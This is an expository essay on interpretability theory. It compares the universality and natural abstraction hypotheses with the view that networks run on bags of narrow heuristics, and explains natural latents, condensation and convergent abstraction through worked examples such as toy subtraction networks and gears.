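# Natural abstractions, convergent learning and domain-specific heuristics in neural networks

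## The two claims and the terms they use

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from training examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks have reached two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. The first, called the universality hypothesis, is that separately trained networks develop similar internal concepts and parts. The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this claim to many kinds of learning systems, including people, and explains the similarity by the structure of the world. The second conclusion is that networks solve their tasks with a large collection of narrow rules, each good for a limited range of inputs, rather than with a general method. If concepts come from the world, one would expect them to be general and common to all learners, but a collection of narrow rules looks more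 like a product of chance and the particular training data.

### How a network computes an answer

A language model is a network that continues text. Given the text "226 − 68 =", a good model continues with 158. It first splits the text into tokens, here the two numbers, the minus sign and the equals sign. It turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these new numbers, called its activation. In the simplest kind of layer, a neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. Finally, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and it answers correctly if 158 has the highest score.

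Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token position carries a running total, the residual stream, and every layer adds two contributions to it. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer turns the vectors h into new ones in two steps:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. In the example, heads can bring the values 226 and 68 to the position of the equals sign, where the model has to produce its answer. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of neurons that processes each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes the residual stream as a shared channel that all these components read from and write to.

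The weights start as random numbers. Training repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures its error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A random seed is a number that determines the random parts of a training run, such as the starting weights and often the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed have the same architecture and dataset but end with different weights. The training distribution is which inputs appear in the examples and how often. If the examples include subtraction only with numbers below 1,000, then "48,226 − 68 =" is off distribution.

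A representation is the pattern of internal activity with which a network encodes an input, such as the vector at the equals sign after the tenth layer. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in an identifiable way, often as a direction in its activity. If the vector shifts along one fixed direction whenever the answer is between 150 and 180, then "answer between 150 and 180" is a feature. The length of the vector's projection onto that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that pushing the activity along the direction must also change what the model does, here by raising the scores of the numbers from 150 to 180. Sometimes one neuron carries one feature, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions as well as single neurons.

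A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out a particular computation. For the subtraction, it might consist of the attention heads that bring the two numbers to the last position and the MLP neurons that then raise the score of 158.

### Universality and natural abstraction

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, asked whether image networks that start from different random weights and perform equally well have learned the same features. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made universality one of three founding claims for the study of circuits. John Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, reached a related idea while working on how to build AI systems that pursue human aims. The opposing view took shape in 2024, when Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, described arithmetic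 in language models as a "bag of heuristics", and the essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* proposed the phrase as a model of neural networks in general. The essay credits Rohin Shah with a similar view, about four years earlier, of systems trained by reinforcement learning.

Olah and colleagues used "universality" for the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." In the strongest case, they wrote, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" that recur across vision networks. They called the claim speculative and their own evidence for it anecdotal, but thought a strong version was worth stating even if it turned out to be false. Li and colleagues had defined convergence more leniently. Under their definition, features may match one to one, or a group of features in one network may represent the same information as a group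 in another. One network might use six neurons for human faces and another five, which leaves one neuron unmatched even though both networks represent the same information about faces.

Universality has a weak and a strong form. Weak universality is the claim that networks trained on similar data learn the same algorithm, though each may encode the quantities involved differently. Strong universality adds that the encodings also match. Barez and colleagues make this distinction and judge the weak form to be better supported. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) make nearly the same distinction in *A Toy Model of Universality*. In their version, strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, while weak universality means that the models share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Much practical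 work depends on which form is true. If strong universality holds, a researcher can work out how a small network operates and apply the findings to a large one, but if only weak universality holds, even a complete account of one network may not apply to another.

Wentworth's hypothesis starts from physical systems, and networks come in only at the end. A gear consists of a vast number of jostling atoms, yet anyone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs just one number, the angle of rotation. Balls that bounce around in a closed box without losing energy behave in much the same way. Their total energy, their number and the volume of the box stay fixed, and chaos soon wipes out all other information about where each ball was. Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

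- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away from it.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learning systems come to use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions, and convergence as more of a mathematical one. A later theorem on "natural latents" addresses part of the convergence question.

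Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, restated the hypothesis more carefully. In this version, learners draw their concepts from a common stock, but each may have a different selection. A person who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but would learn it from a few examples. The stock is also roughly discrete. Some systems track a gear's speed of rotation, some its temperature and some both, but they do not each track a different blend, such as the speed plus three tenths of the temperature. On this reading, a smooth spread of blends, with a different one in every network, would count against the hypothesis, but a concept missing from one network would not.

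The universality hypothesis is the claim that networks resemble one another, whatever the cause. The natural abstraction hypothesis adds a cause and extends the comparison to human beings, but it doesn't specify how a network stores a concept. Two networks can both track the gear's angle without sharing a direction or neuron. Wentworth is interested in the hypothesis because people care about trees, cars and other people, not about arrangements of particles. If an AI system forms the same concepts on its own, specifying what people want from it becomes much easier.

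### The heuristics claim

There are at least three ways to get from "226 − 68 =" to 158. The first is a general procedure, such as the column subtraction that children learn at school, which works for numbers of any length. Another is memory, although a table of answers for every pair of numbers below 1,000 would need a million entries. The heuristics claim concerns a third way, which lies between them. A domain-specific heuristic is a simple rule, learned from data, that works for a limited range of inputs. Imagine a network with these three:

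- If the first number is a little over 220 and the second a little under 70, raise the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180.
- If the first number ends in 6 and the second in 8, raise the scores of all numbers that end in 8.
- If division by three leaves 1 for the first number and 2 for the second, raise the scores of all numbers for which it leaves 2.

Many numbers fit one or two of these rules, but only 158 fits all three, so the network outputs 158 without carrying out a subtraction. This is a bag of heuristics, meaning many rules whose separate contributions add up to the output, with no general procedure behind them. Unlike memorization, it can answer questions that never occurred in training, but it can fail where column subtraction would work. Given 48,226 − 68, for example, a network with no range rule for numbers of that size has only the last digit and the remainder, which leave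 thousands of candidates.

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* extends the picture to everything that networks do. The essay describes a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function", places several of them in each layer, and explains a network's success on new inputs by new combinations of old rules. It allows that networks may plan, search or hold an internal model of the world, and holds that heuristics can combine to produce these abilities. The essay concedes that the claim therefore risks ruling nothing out, because any computation can be broken into simple rules if there is no limit on their number. Likewise, in the subtraction example, a bag with a range rule for every interval and a digit rule for every pair of endings would get every answer right, and one could fairly call it an algorithm. The claim has content if it adds that the rules are few and simple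 enough for people to understand, or that they leave gaps where a general procedure would leave none. The essay also warns of a bias in the evidence, since simple rules are easier for researchers to find than complicated structures.

### Four things that two networks can share

"The networks have learned the same thing" can mean any of the following.

1. They share behaviour if they give the same outputs for the same inputs.
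2. They share information if the same facts about the input can be recovered from their internal activity, by whatever calculation.
3. They share geometry if their activity arranges the inputs in the same way, so that inputs that lie close together in one network lie close together in the other.
4. They share an algorithm if they get from input to output by the same steps.

Whether two models agree in behaviour depends on the range of inputs considered. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) starts from the known fact that language models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed can score alike on familiar inputs and still generalise differently. Agreement on familiar inputs therefore does not guarantee agreement on inputs outside the training distribution, still less similar internal workings.

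Two very small networks illustrate this. Each receives the numbers a and b and has two layers that only multiply by weights and add. In network A, the first layer passes both numbers on, so its activity for 226 − 68 is (226, 68), and the second layer multiplies them by 1 and −1 and adds the results. In network B, the first layer computes a and a − b, which gives (226, 158), and the second layer multiplies these by 0 and 1 and adds the results. Both networks compute a − b for every pair of numbers, so both output 158 here. Their first layers also hold the same information, since 68 can be recovered from B's activity as 226 − 158. But the geometry differs, as the distances between the first-layer activities for a few inputs show.

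| Input | Activity in A | Distance from 226 − 68 in A | Activity in B | Distance from 226 − 68 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 226 − 44 | (226, 44) | 24 | (226, 182) | 24 |
| 206 − 48 | (206, 48) | 28.3 | (206, 158) | 20 |

In A, 226 − 68 is closer to the problem with the same first number, while in B it is closer to the problem with the same answer. A researcher who compared only the geometry would find a difference that no behavioural test could reveal.

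Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case for two-layer networks of this kind. If W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the first and second layers, the output for an input x is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input. If Q only rotates or reflects the middle layer's activity, the distances between inputs in that layer stay the same, but any other Q can change them. Braun and colleagues proved that networks with the lowest possible training error can have almost any arrangement of inputs in their middle layer, and one of their examples is shaped like an elephant. Additional requirements can remove this freedom. For example, if the weights must be as small as possible, the training data completely determine the similarities between inputs. Requiring robustness to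 noise in the weights also ties the representation to the task, but requiring robustness to noise in the inputs does not. When two networks share the same geometry, the similarity may therefore reflect a common pressure during training as well as the common task.

The inference also fails in the other direction. If network A's second-layer weights are both changed to 1, it adds instead of subtracting and its answer becomes 294, although the information and geometry in the middle layer are unchanged. This is consistent with the proof in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) that similar representations guarantee similar function, because "function" there means the tasks that one could solve using a representation. Both the sum and the difference can be computed from (226, 68), and the proof does not determine which of them a given network computes.

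Algorithms are the hardest of the four to compare. Network A subtracts in its second layer and network B in its first, and it is not obvious whether they use the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point to earlier work in which one algorithm fits many circuits and vice versa. They propose to call two algorithmic descriptions equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Similarity of representations in a single pair of networks is not enough to determine whether their algorithms are equivalent, but Sun and Toneva prove that similarity across many variants of each network can be. The variants are made by altering the components that play no part in the task.

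Most published comparisons use single pairs of networks and score either their outputs or their activity. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such scores, treats each kind as a partial view. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) argues that the usual scores capture what a population of neurons does collectively but miss how the work is divided among them. Scores based on activity also vary with the inputs the researcher chooses. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) avoids this by comparing weights directly, but its method requires networks with special activation functions.

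The claims about shared concepts and narrow rules differ in which of these four things they concern. Natural abstraction is mainly about information, specifically which summaries of the world a learner keeps. Strong universality is about both geometry and algorithm, and weak universality is about the algorithm alone. The heuristics claim is also about the algorithm, but it describes the kind of algorithm a single network has and does not compare networks. Two networks with the same set of narrow rules would therefore satisfy both the heuristics claim and weak universality. These two claims conflict only if many different sets of rules fit the training data about equally well, so that the seed determines which set a network learns. Networks can then agree in their answers, and even in the facts they encode, while computing those answers in different ways. If the data or the training process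 instead favours one set of rules, narrow rules can be as universal as any general procedure.

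## Natural abstractions and the theorem on shared latent variables

The subtraction networks A and B gave the same answers from different internal numbers. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised the same problem for science: two theories can agree in every prediction and still describe the world in unrelated terms. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) contrast this with how easily people understand one another. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear it. Wentworth and Lorell prove part of what the natural abstraction hypothesis needs to explain such agreement. For two agents that make the same predictions, they show exactly when one can be sure that the other's concept contains its own.

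### What the hypothesis claims

Wentworth had divided the hypothesis into abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner instead divided it into two claims that they thought people were conflating. Their universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. Unlike the universality hypothesis about networks, it also covers people, and it concerns concepts rather than circuits. Their redundant information hypothesis is a mathematical proposal that natural abstractions are functions of information that a system contains many times over. The universality hypothesis could be true even if the redundant information hypothesis is false, because learners might share concepts that have nothing to do with redundancy.

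One can work out how fast a gear is turning from the average velocity of the atoms in any small patch and the patch's distance from the axis. Every patch gives the same speed, so this information is redundant. The thermal motion of a single atom cannot be inferred from a distant patch. Under the redundant information hypothesis, learners keep the speed of rotation and ignore the atom's thermal motion.

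Redundancy alone does not determine which variables count as concepts. The gear's temperature can also be inferred from any patch, and so can every blend of speed and temperature, so the claim that abstractions form a roughly discrete set needs a separate reason for excluding the blends. Chan, Lang and Jenner allow for some variation, because learners with different aims and surroundings may do best with slightly different abstractions, but the variation has to be small enough that neighbouring concepts stay distinct.

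Little information is redundant because physical influences are local. A fact about one place reaches a distant place only through many intermediate steps. Noise destroys part of it at most of these steps, and chaos speeds up the loss. A mouse fleeing from a cat can ignore the movements of single hairs, because their effects vanish before they reach it. The cat's position and direction matter to the mouse, and would matter to an animal with quite different aims. Wentworth formalized this argument as the "telephone theorem". In a chain of variables where each depends only on the one before it, information about the first variable can never increase from one link to the next. Since it cannot fall below zero, it levels off. Wentworth interprets this to mean that the information left in the limit is carried by quantities that stay exactly equal along the chain, such as the total energy of the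 balls in a closed box.

### When one agent's concept is a function of another's

The two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the states of two distant regions of gas in a closed container. They agree on the probability of every combination of X₁ and X₂. Each model also contains a latent variable, a quantity the agent does not observe directly but uses to explain the observables. Alice's latent and Bob's may be quite different. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers, whatever latent he uses.

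Whether Alice can have this guarantee depends on two properties. A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent of each other given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ then accounts for all the statistical dependence among the observables. Wentworth and Lorell assume mediation for both agents' latents because they think a latent should fully explain that dependence.

A latent is redundant if each observable on its own is enough to work it out, or nearly enough:

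H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

The conditional entropy H(Λ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after learning X₁. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. If H(Λ | X₁) is zero, X₁ determines Λ. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because one patch is enough to show the colour.

A natural latent is a latent with both properties. The temperature of the gas is a natural latent to a good approximation, because either region gives a very precise estimate of it, and chaos makes the detailed states of distant regions nearly independent given the temperature.

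The central theorem links a latent that mediates to a latent that is redundant. If Λ mediates between the observables and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′, with a remaining uncertainty of at most

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_red is the ε of the redundancy condition, and ε_med is the amount of information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but a short argument is enough for two observables and no errors. In that case, redundancy means that Λ′ is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so any function of X₁ is independent of any function of X₂. Since Λ′ is a function of each, it must be independent of itself given Λ. If Λ′ takes some value with probability p given Λ, then p = p × p, so p is either 0 or 1. Λ′ therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ, which means it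 is a function of Λ.

The error bound comes from the same reasoning with the leftovers counted. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ has a part that X₁ would remove and a part that it would leave, and the part it would leave is at most H(Λ′ | X₁). What X₁ reveals about Λ′ beyond Λ must either be information that X₁ shares with X₂, which is at most ε_med, or concern the part of Λ′ that X₂ leaves open, which is at most H(Λ′ | X₂). Adding up gives

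H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

and each of the last two terms is at most ε_red.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Since Bob's latent mediates by assumption, Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he has chosen. If Bob's latent is also natural, the theorem applies in both directions, and the two latents are the same variable up to a relabelling of its values.

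The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which mediates trivially because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, and a latent that is a function of each observable is redundant. Alice therefore has the guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

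### A coin with unknown bias

In a numerical example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin whose bias, its probability of heads, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables X₁ and X₂. The bias is a mediator with no error, because the flips are independent given the bias. The majority result of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second batch usually has the same majority.

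By direct calculation, someone who has seen only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. A rough estimate gives about the same figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so there is substantial uncertainty only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. This has probability about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then about one bit. With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, so only one of the two redundancy terms contributes, and the bound drops to 0.058 bits.

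Neither the majority nor the bias is a good natural latent by the entropy condition. The majority does not mediate between the two batches, because among coins that mostly land heads, 900 heads in the first batch still suggests about 900 in the second. The bias mediates between them, but neither batch determines its exact value. Earlier work on natural latents also used a looser, "stochastic" definition, in which each of the three variables Λ, X₁ and X₂ mediates between the other two. The bias comes much closer to satisfying this definition, since after 1,000 flips another 1,000 refine the estimate only slightly.

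This left open whether every latent of the looser kind has a strict, "deterministic" counterpart of similar quality. *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025), which offered a prize for an answer, gives an example in which X₁ yields a five-bit estimate of the latent. The first bit is reliable and the last is mostly noise, so dropping the later bits loses little and leaves a latent that either observable nearly determines. A general proof was hard to find. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes counterexamples to one step of an attempted proof, along with empirical evidence for the conjecture. The proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (August 2025) had an invalid step that its authors could not repair, and a new proof appeared on 11 August 2026. The result is useful in practice because stochastic natural latents are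 fairly easy to look for in a dataset, as triples of variables in which each mediates between the other two, and one can then compute the exact quantity that such a triple shares.

### What the guarantee depends on

Alice and Bob must assign the same probability to every combination of the observables, though they may disagree about the rest of the world. The theorem's error terms allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but the agreement on predictions must be exact. Trained networks do not meet this standard. Two language models of different sizes give somewhat different probabilities for the next word, and networks that match on familiar inputs can differ on unfamiliar ones.

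The agents must also divide the world into the same observables. *Natural Abstractions* illustrates why with two particles on a line that are either both on the positive side or both on the negative side. If X₁ and X₂ are the two positions, either one is enough to determine the side, so that information is redundant. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Only the centre of mass then shows which side they are on, so the information is no longer redundant.

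Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours dividing things up by place. In his view, it makes no sense to mix the states of five distant patches of space into one variable, and how an agent describes each single patch does not affect the result. One of the three critics objected that describing many particles by their common centre of mass and their distances from it seems reasonable, even though it mixes particles that are far apart. Wentworth's reply works well for gears and gases but less well for text, where it is unclear which stretches of words should count as X₁ and X₂. Even if place does determine the variables, learners with different senses may not start from the same observables, which bears on whether shared abstractions come from the world or from similar learners.

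A natural latent need not exist. An exact one requires a quantity that each observable determines on its own and that makes the observables independent once it is known. For example, two rain gauges might each record rain on half of all days and agree on three days out of four. All four combinations of wet and dry occur, so the only quantity that both gauges determine individually is a constant. A constant does not explain why the gauges tend to agree, so there is no exact natural latent. If Alice explains the agreement by a weather front and Bob by the region's humidity, the theorem does not guarantee that their variables correspond. The proven error bound also grows with the number of observables, so it is poor for 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. Treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other probably gives a much better bound.

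Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees only what one could compute from Bob's latent, which may be just a copy of the raw data X₁. Chan, Lang and Jenner had raised this objection to the earlier results, using the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling function that is easy to apply and practically impossible to undo. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original but is useless to anyone who wants to read it. People who expect AI systems to share human concepts usually expect translation to be fairly easy, and information theory cannot express that claim. Wentworth agreed entirely and said that the encoding of abstractions was the main thing then under study. The theorem therefore covers only information, one of the four things that two networks can share, and does not show whether a network computes with that information by a general procedure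 or by narrow rules.

Finally, the theorem does not model learning. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that learners should find natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that predicts one part of the world from another through a narrow channel should send the natural latent and little else. It is also the largest redundant quantity, which suits a system that must keep working when single inputs fail. This argument is reasonable, but a network with spare capacity is under less pressure to find the smallest mediator. Settling whether learners find natural latents would take a selection theorem, meaning a proof that a system under a given pressure develops a given property. *Natural Abstractions* pointed out in 2023 that no such theorem implied any form of the universality hypothesis, and the 2025 theorem is not a selection theorem. A reader who later reviewed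 the critique added that the programme needs learning theory to establish which abstractions a learner can acquire from a realistic amount of data and computation.

### Finite systems and missing experiments

Some of the 2023 objections concerned a weakness that the later theorem repaired. Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated its appeal with a box of gas. Someone with complete knowledge of the starting conditions and enough computing power could predict the velocity of particle number 57 after a long time by simulating every collision. Anyone with much less than that, whether a person or a superintelligence, can do no better than the standard distribution of velocities for a gas of that energy. The hope is that trees and windows are like energy in that no slightly cleverer alternative would improve predictions a little.

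Soares found that Wentworth's mathematics did not support this hope. The telephone theorem applied only to infinitely many variables, whereas the world contains a finite number of windows, and the theorem's result in the limit did not follow from any approximate result for large finite systems. Chan, Lang and Jenner made a related point about the gear, whose speed is useful to someone a few feet away but is lost in noise in another galaxy. The concepts people care about apply at intermediate distances, and results about an infinite limit may not describe them.

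Wentworth accepted this criticism and later admitted that the finite case had been harder than expected. *Natural Latents: The Math* (December 2023) then introduced a framework that could handle approximation, and the 2025 theorem quantifies the error for two batches of 1,000 flips. The criticism was correct about the mathematics of the time but does not apply to the newer theorem.

Other objections still stand. Wentworth had called it "basically proven" that the relevant summaries are far smaller than the systems they describe. Chan, Lang and Jenner answered that none of the theorems dealt with the size of the summaries, and Wentworth admitted having been overexcited. The 2025 theorem does not limit the size of a natural latent either. Wentworth had also hoped to show that, given the redundant information, the rest of a system follows a distribution of a simple standard form. The proof failed,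 and Wentworth gave an 80 percent chance that the statement itself is false.

The theorems also don't establish that abstractions are discrete. If the pair of speed and temperature is a natural latent of the gear, then so is the pair of temperature and any blend of the two, because each pair is a function of the other. Soares expected that a definition loose enough to include windows would also include a great many other natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which of them it attends to. If so, two learners could have few abstractions in common even if natural abstractions are plentiful.

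The critics also worried about the lack of experiments. Wentworth had always called the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim, yet almost two years after the project was announced, no major test had appeared. Wentworth mentioned some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and argued that it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing until the details of the theory were settled. The 2025 update of *The Plan* proposes to learn about abstraction by checking the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems. Such checks can show that the world contains good summaries, but not that separately trained networks learn them.

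### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but a model of the world usually has many parts. Suppose that four sensors each report three facts: whether the wind is from the north or the south, whether the door of their room is open, and whether their own lamp is lit. Sensors 1 and 2 are in one room, and sensors 3 and 4 are in another. The seven facts (one wind, two doors, four lamps) are independent, and each carries one bit. The wind is the only fact that all four sensors report. But given the wind, sensors 1 and 2 still agree about their door, so the wind does not mediate, and the four sensors together have no natural latent.

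Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, handles such cases by giving each latent its own range of observables. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk whose clerks keep answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag, and the aim is to carry as little text as possible. Material that two answers share should therefore go into its own notebook. Ordinary compression instead minimises the total length of the text, so it may leave everything in one unreadable block.

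In the mathematical version, the questions are observables and the notebooks are latents. The score for a group of observables is the total entropy of all latents that contribute to at least one of them, counting only the information each latent adds to those with a wider range. This score is never lower than the entropy of the observables, and a condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every group. With separate latents for the wind, the doors and the lamps, the score is three bits for sensor 1 and four for sensors 1 and 2 together, exactly the amount of information in their reports. If a single latent holds everything, the score is seven bits for any group of sensors.

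Two perfect condensations of the same observables must correspond to each other. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains that each latent in one model is a function of the matching latent in the other and all the latents above that one, meaning those whose range includes the matching latent's range and more. The matching latent alone may not be enough. In the example, one model might store whether the door is open, and another whether "door open" and "wind from the north" are both true or both false. Either variable can be worked out from the other only if we also know whether the wind is from the north. Gillen and Chiang also prove that any natural latent yields a condensation with at most twice the error, and that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of the agreement between condensations.

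Condensation thus partly divides shared information into separate concepts, but it merges all latents that contribute to the same observables. Every patch of the gear reveals both the speed and the temperature, so condensation puts them in one variable and still doesn't favor them over blends of the two. The theory also still assumes that the agents agree on some observables to begin with, such as the readings of scientific instruments, as Demski noted in *Condensation and relevance* (2026).

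A good condensation, like a natural latent, does not always exist. Take two fair coins and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of the three variables are independent, so no two share information that a latent could hold. Storing the three separately takes three bits, although together they contain only two. Demski also objects that the theory counts what the clerk has to fetch but not the work of computing an answer from it, so the problem of the one-way permutation remains. For neural networks, Demski suggests treating the internal activations as the observables and condensing them into more readable features.

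*Research directions in condensation* (2026) loosens the requirements. In an "almost perfect" condensation, a latent has to be recoverable only from a large enough number of the observables it influences, not from every one. The main example is a set of dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum of two rolls from different dice. With enough observations, the biases are recoverable, and two such models should correspond latent by latent, provided the latents influence clearly different sets of observations. The essay describes these consequences informally, without a proof, and includes a request for less artificial examples.

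Natural scenes are harder because their parts come in overlapping sizes. Seeing the rough shape of a tree may require some information about its branches, so the latents for the tree and for a branch do not separate cleanly. Chan, Lang and Jenner asked in 2023 whether levels of abstraction are distinct or blend into one another. They blend in a random walk, a path that moves up or down at random at each step. One model might summarise the path by its position at the halfway point, then at the midpoints of the two halves, and so on. Another might use slightly different times. Both models are legitimate, but their latents do not match one to one. *Research directions in condensation* expects only that a few latents of one model nearly determine each latent of the other.

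## Whether shared abstractions come from the world or from similar learners

The theorem on natural latents assumes two agents that divide the world into the same observables and predict them equally well. Learners that meet this condition usually have much else in common, such as their senses, goals or the data they learned from. If they form the same concept, the cause could be the structure of the world or these similarities.

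Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, distinguishes natural abstractions from convergent ones in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026). An abstraction is natural if the structure of the world determines it, as with the temperature of a gas. It is merely convergent if learners reach it because they face similar data and pressures, so that changing either could lead them to a different abstraction. The convergent abstraction hypothesis is that different systems often reach the same abstraction under such shared conditions. This is a weaker claim than the natural abstraction hypothesis because it leaves open how much of the agreement is due to the world, and Kulveit thinks it is more likely to be true.

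### The analogy with convergent evolution

Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but nearly the same shape. All of them had to move fast through water without wasting energy, and few body shapes allow that. Biologists call this convergent evolution. But the shape also depends on the backbone, which all three had from the start and which evolved only once, by accident. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water without a backbone and look nothing like sharks.

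Kulveit applies the same reasoning to training, and expects two learners to converge if they have similar data, face similar selection pressures and perform similar tasks, and if those tasks have a limited number of good solutions. The most general pressure is the need to limit computation, which favours short descriptions. An exact physical description of an apple would need about 10²⁵ numbers, but for most purposes its position and momentum are enough. Because this description is so much shorter, Kulveit expects animal brains, vision networks and even video compression software to treat the apple as a single object.

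The data that learners share can be similar at four levels:

- Physics: every learner in this universe encounters lasting objects, causes and effects, and three dimensions of space.
- Scale: people live among things that measure about a metre, weigh about a kilogram and change within about a second.
- Senses: an animal that relies on sonar or smell forms different abstractions from one that relies on sight.
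- Human culture: a system trained on human text and pictures also takes in the categories people use.

Kulveit illustrates this with visitors from another planet. Physics alone should lead them to arithmetic, geometry and rough notions of object and cause. If they also lived at our scale and in similar surroundings, they would probably have concepts like liquid, container, tool and obstacle. They would get the concepts of apples, chairs, money and promises only by studying the Earth or learning from human data. On this account, concepts differ in how many of the four levels two learners must share before both have them.

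### Differences in senses and goals

Suppose two systems explore the same surroundings with the same goals, but one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera. Only the first forms the concept "blue". A defender of natural abstractions can fairly reply that the second system never received the information, and that the hypothesis allows learners to form different subsets of the same abstractions. But if defenders use differences in senses, memory or goals to excuse every missing concept, the hypothesis is reduced to the claim that identical learners form identical concepts.

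A stronger reply is that a learner can often get around the limits of its senses. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, learned language through touch. The second system could use coloured filters to discover that light comes in different wavelengths, much as people discovered ultraviolet light and radio waves without being able to see them. Wavelength therefore has a good claim to be a natural abstraction, but the boundary of "blue" has a weaker one, because the wavelengths of light do not determine where blue ends and green begins. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* used blue as an example when objecting that languages, cultures and even academic fields form different abstractions although human brains are nearly identical.

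A toy game illustrates how goals affect which concepts a learner forms. A player sees a six-by-six grid of squares, each black or white at random, and can move a cursor and flip the colour of the square under it. It scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. A player with plenty of memory could store a separate rule for each position and colour, 72 in all. A player with little memory would do better with the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", which reduce the 72 rules to four. If only the scoring changed, so that points went to white squares on the outer rim and black squares in the middle, a second player with the same view and the same small memory would form the concepts "rim" and "middle" instead.

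The starting colours are independent of one another, so the grid has no shared information for a natural latent to capture, and both pairs of concepts come entirely from the goals. Learners here form useful abstractions even though the world contains no natural ones. But a learner that has to predict the finished grids of both players needs both pairs of concepts, whatever its own goal is. A learner with broad aims should therefore depend less on any single goal for its concepts, which is why defenders of the hypothesis expect the clearest agreement among very capable, general systems.

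Even for a gas in a box, the standard example of a natural abstraction, the right summary depends partly on what an observer can measure and control. Suppose a partition separates two gases at the same temperature and pressure that differ only in the mass of their atomic nuclei. An observer who cannot tell them apart sees no change when the partition is removed, and can describe the whole system by its energy, volume and number of particles. An observer who can tell them apart also needs to know the proportion of each gas on each side, and could in principle extract useful work as they mix. The two summaries are still compatible, because the second only adds a variable to the first, which fits the picture of a common stock of abstractions.

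### Adversarial examples

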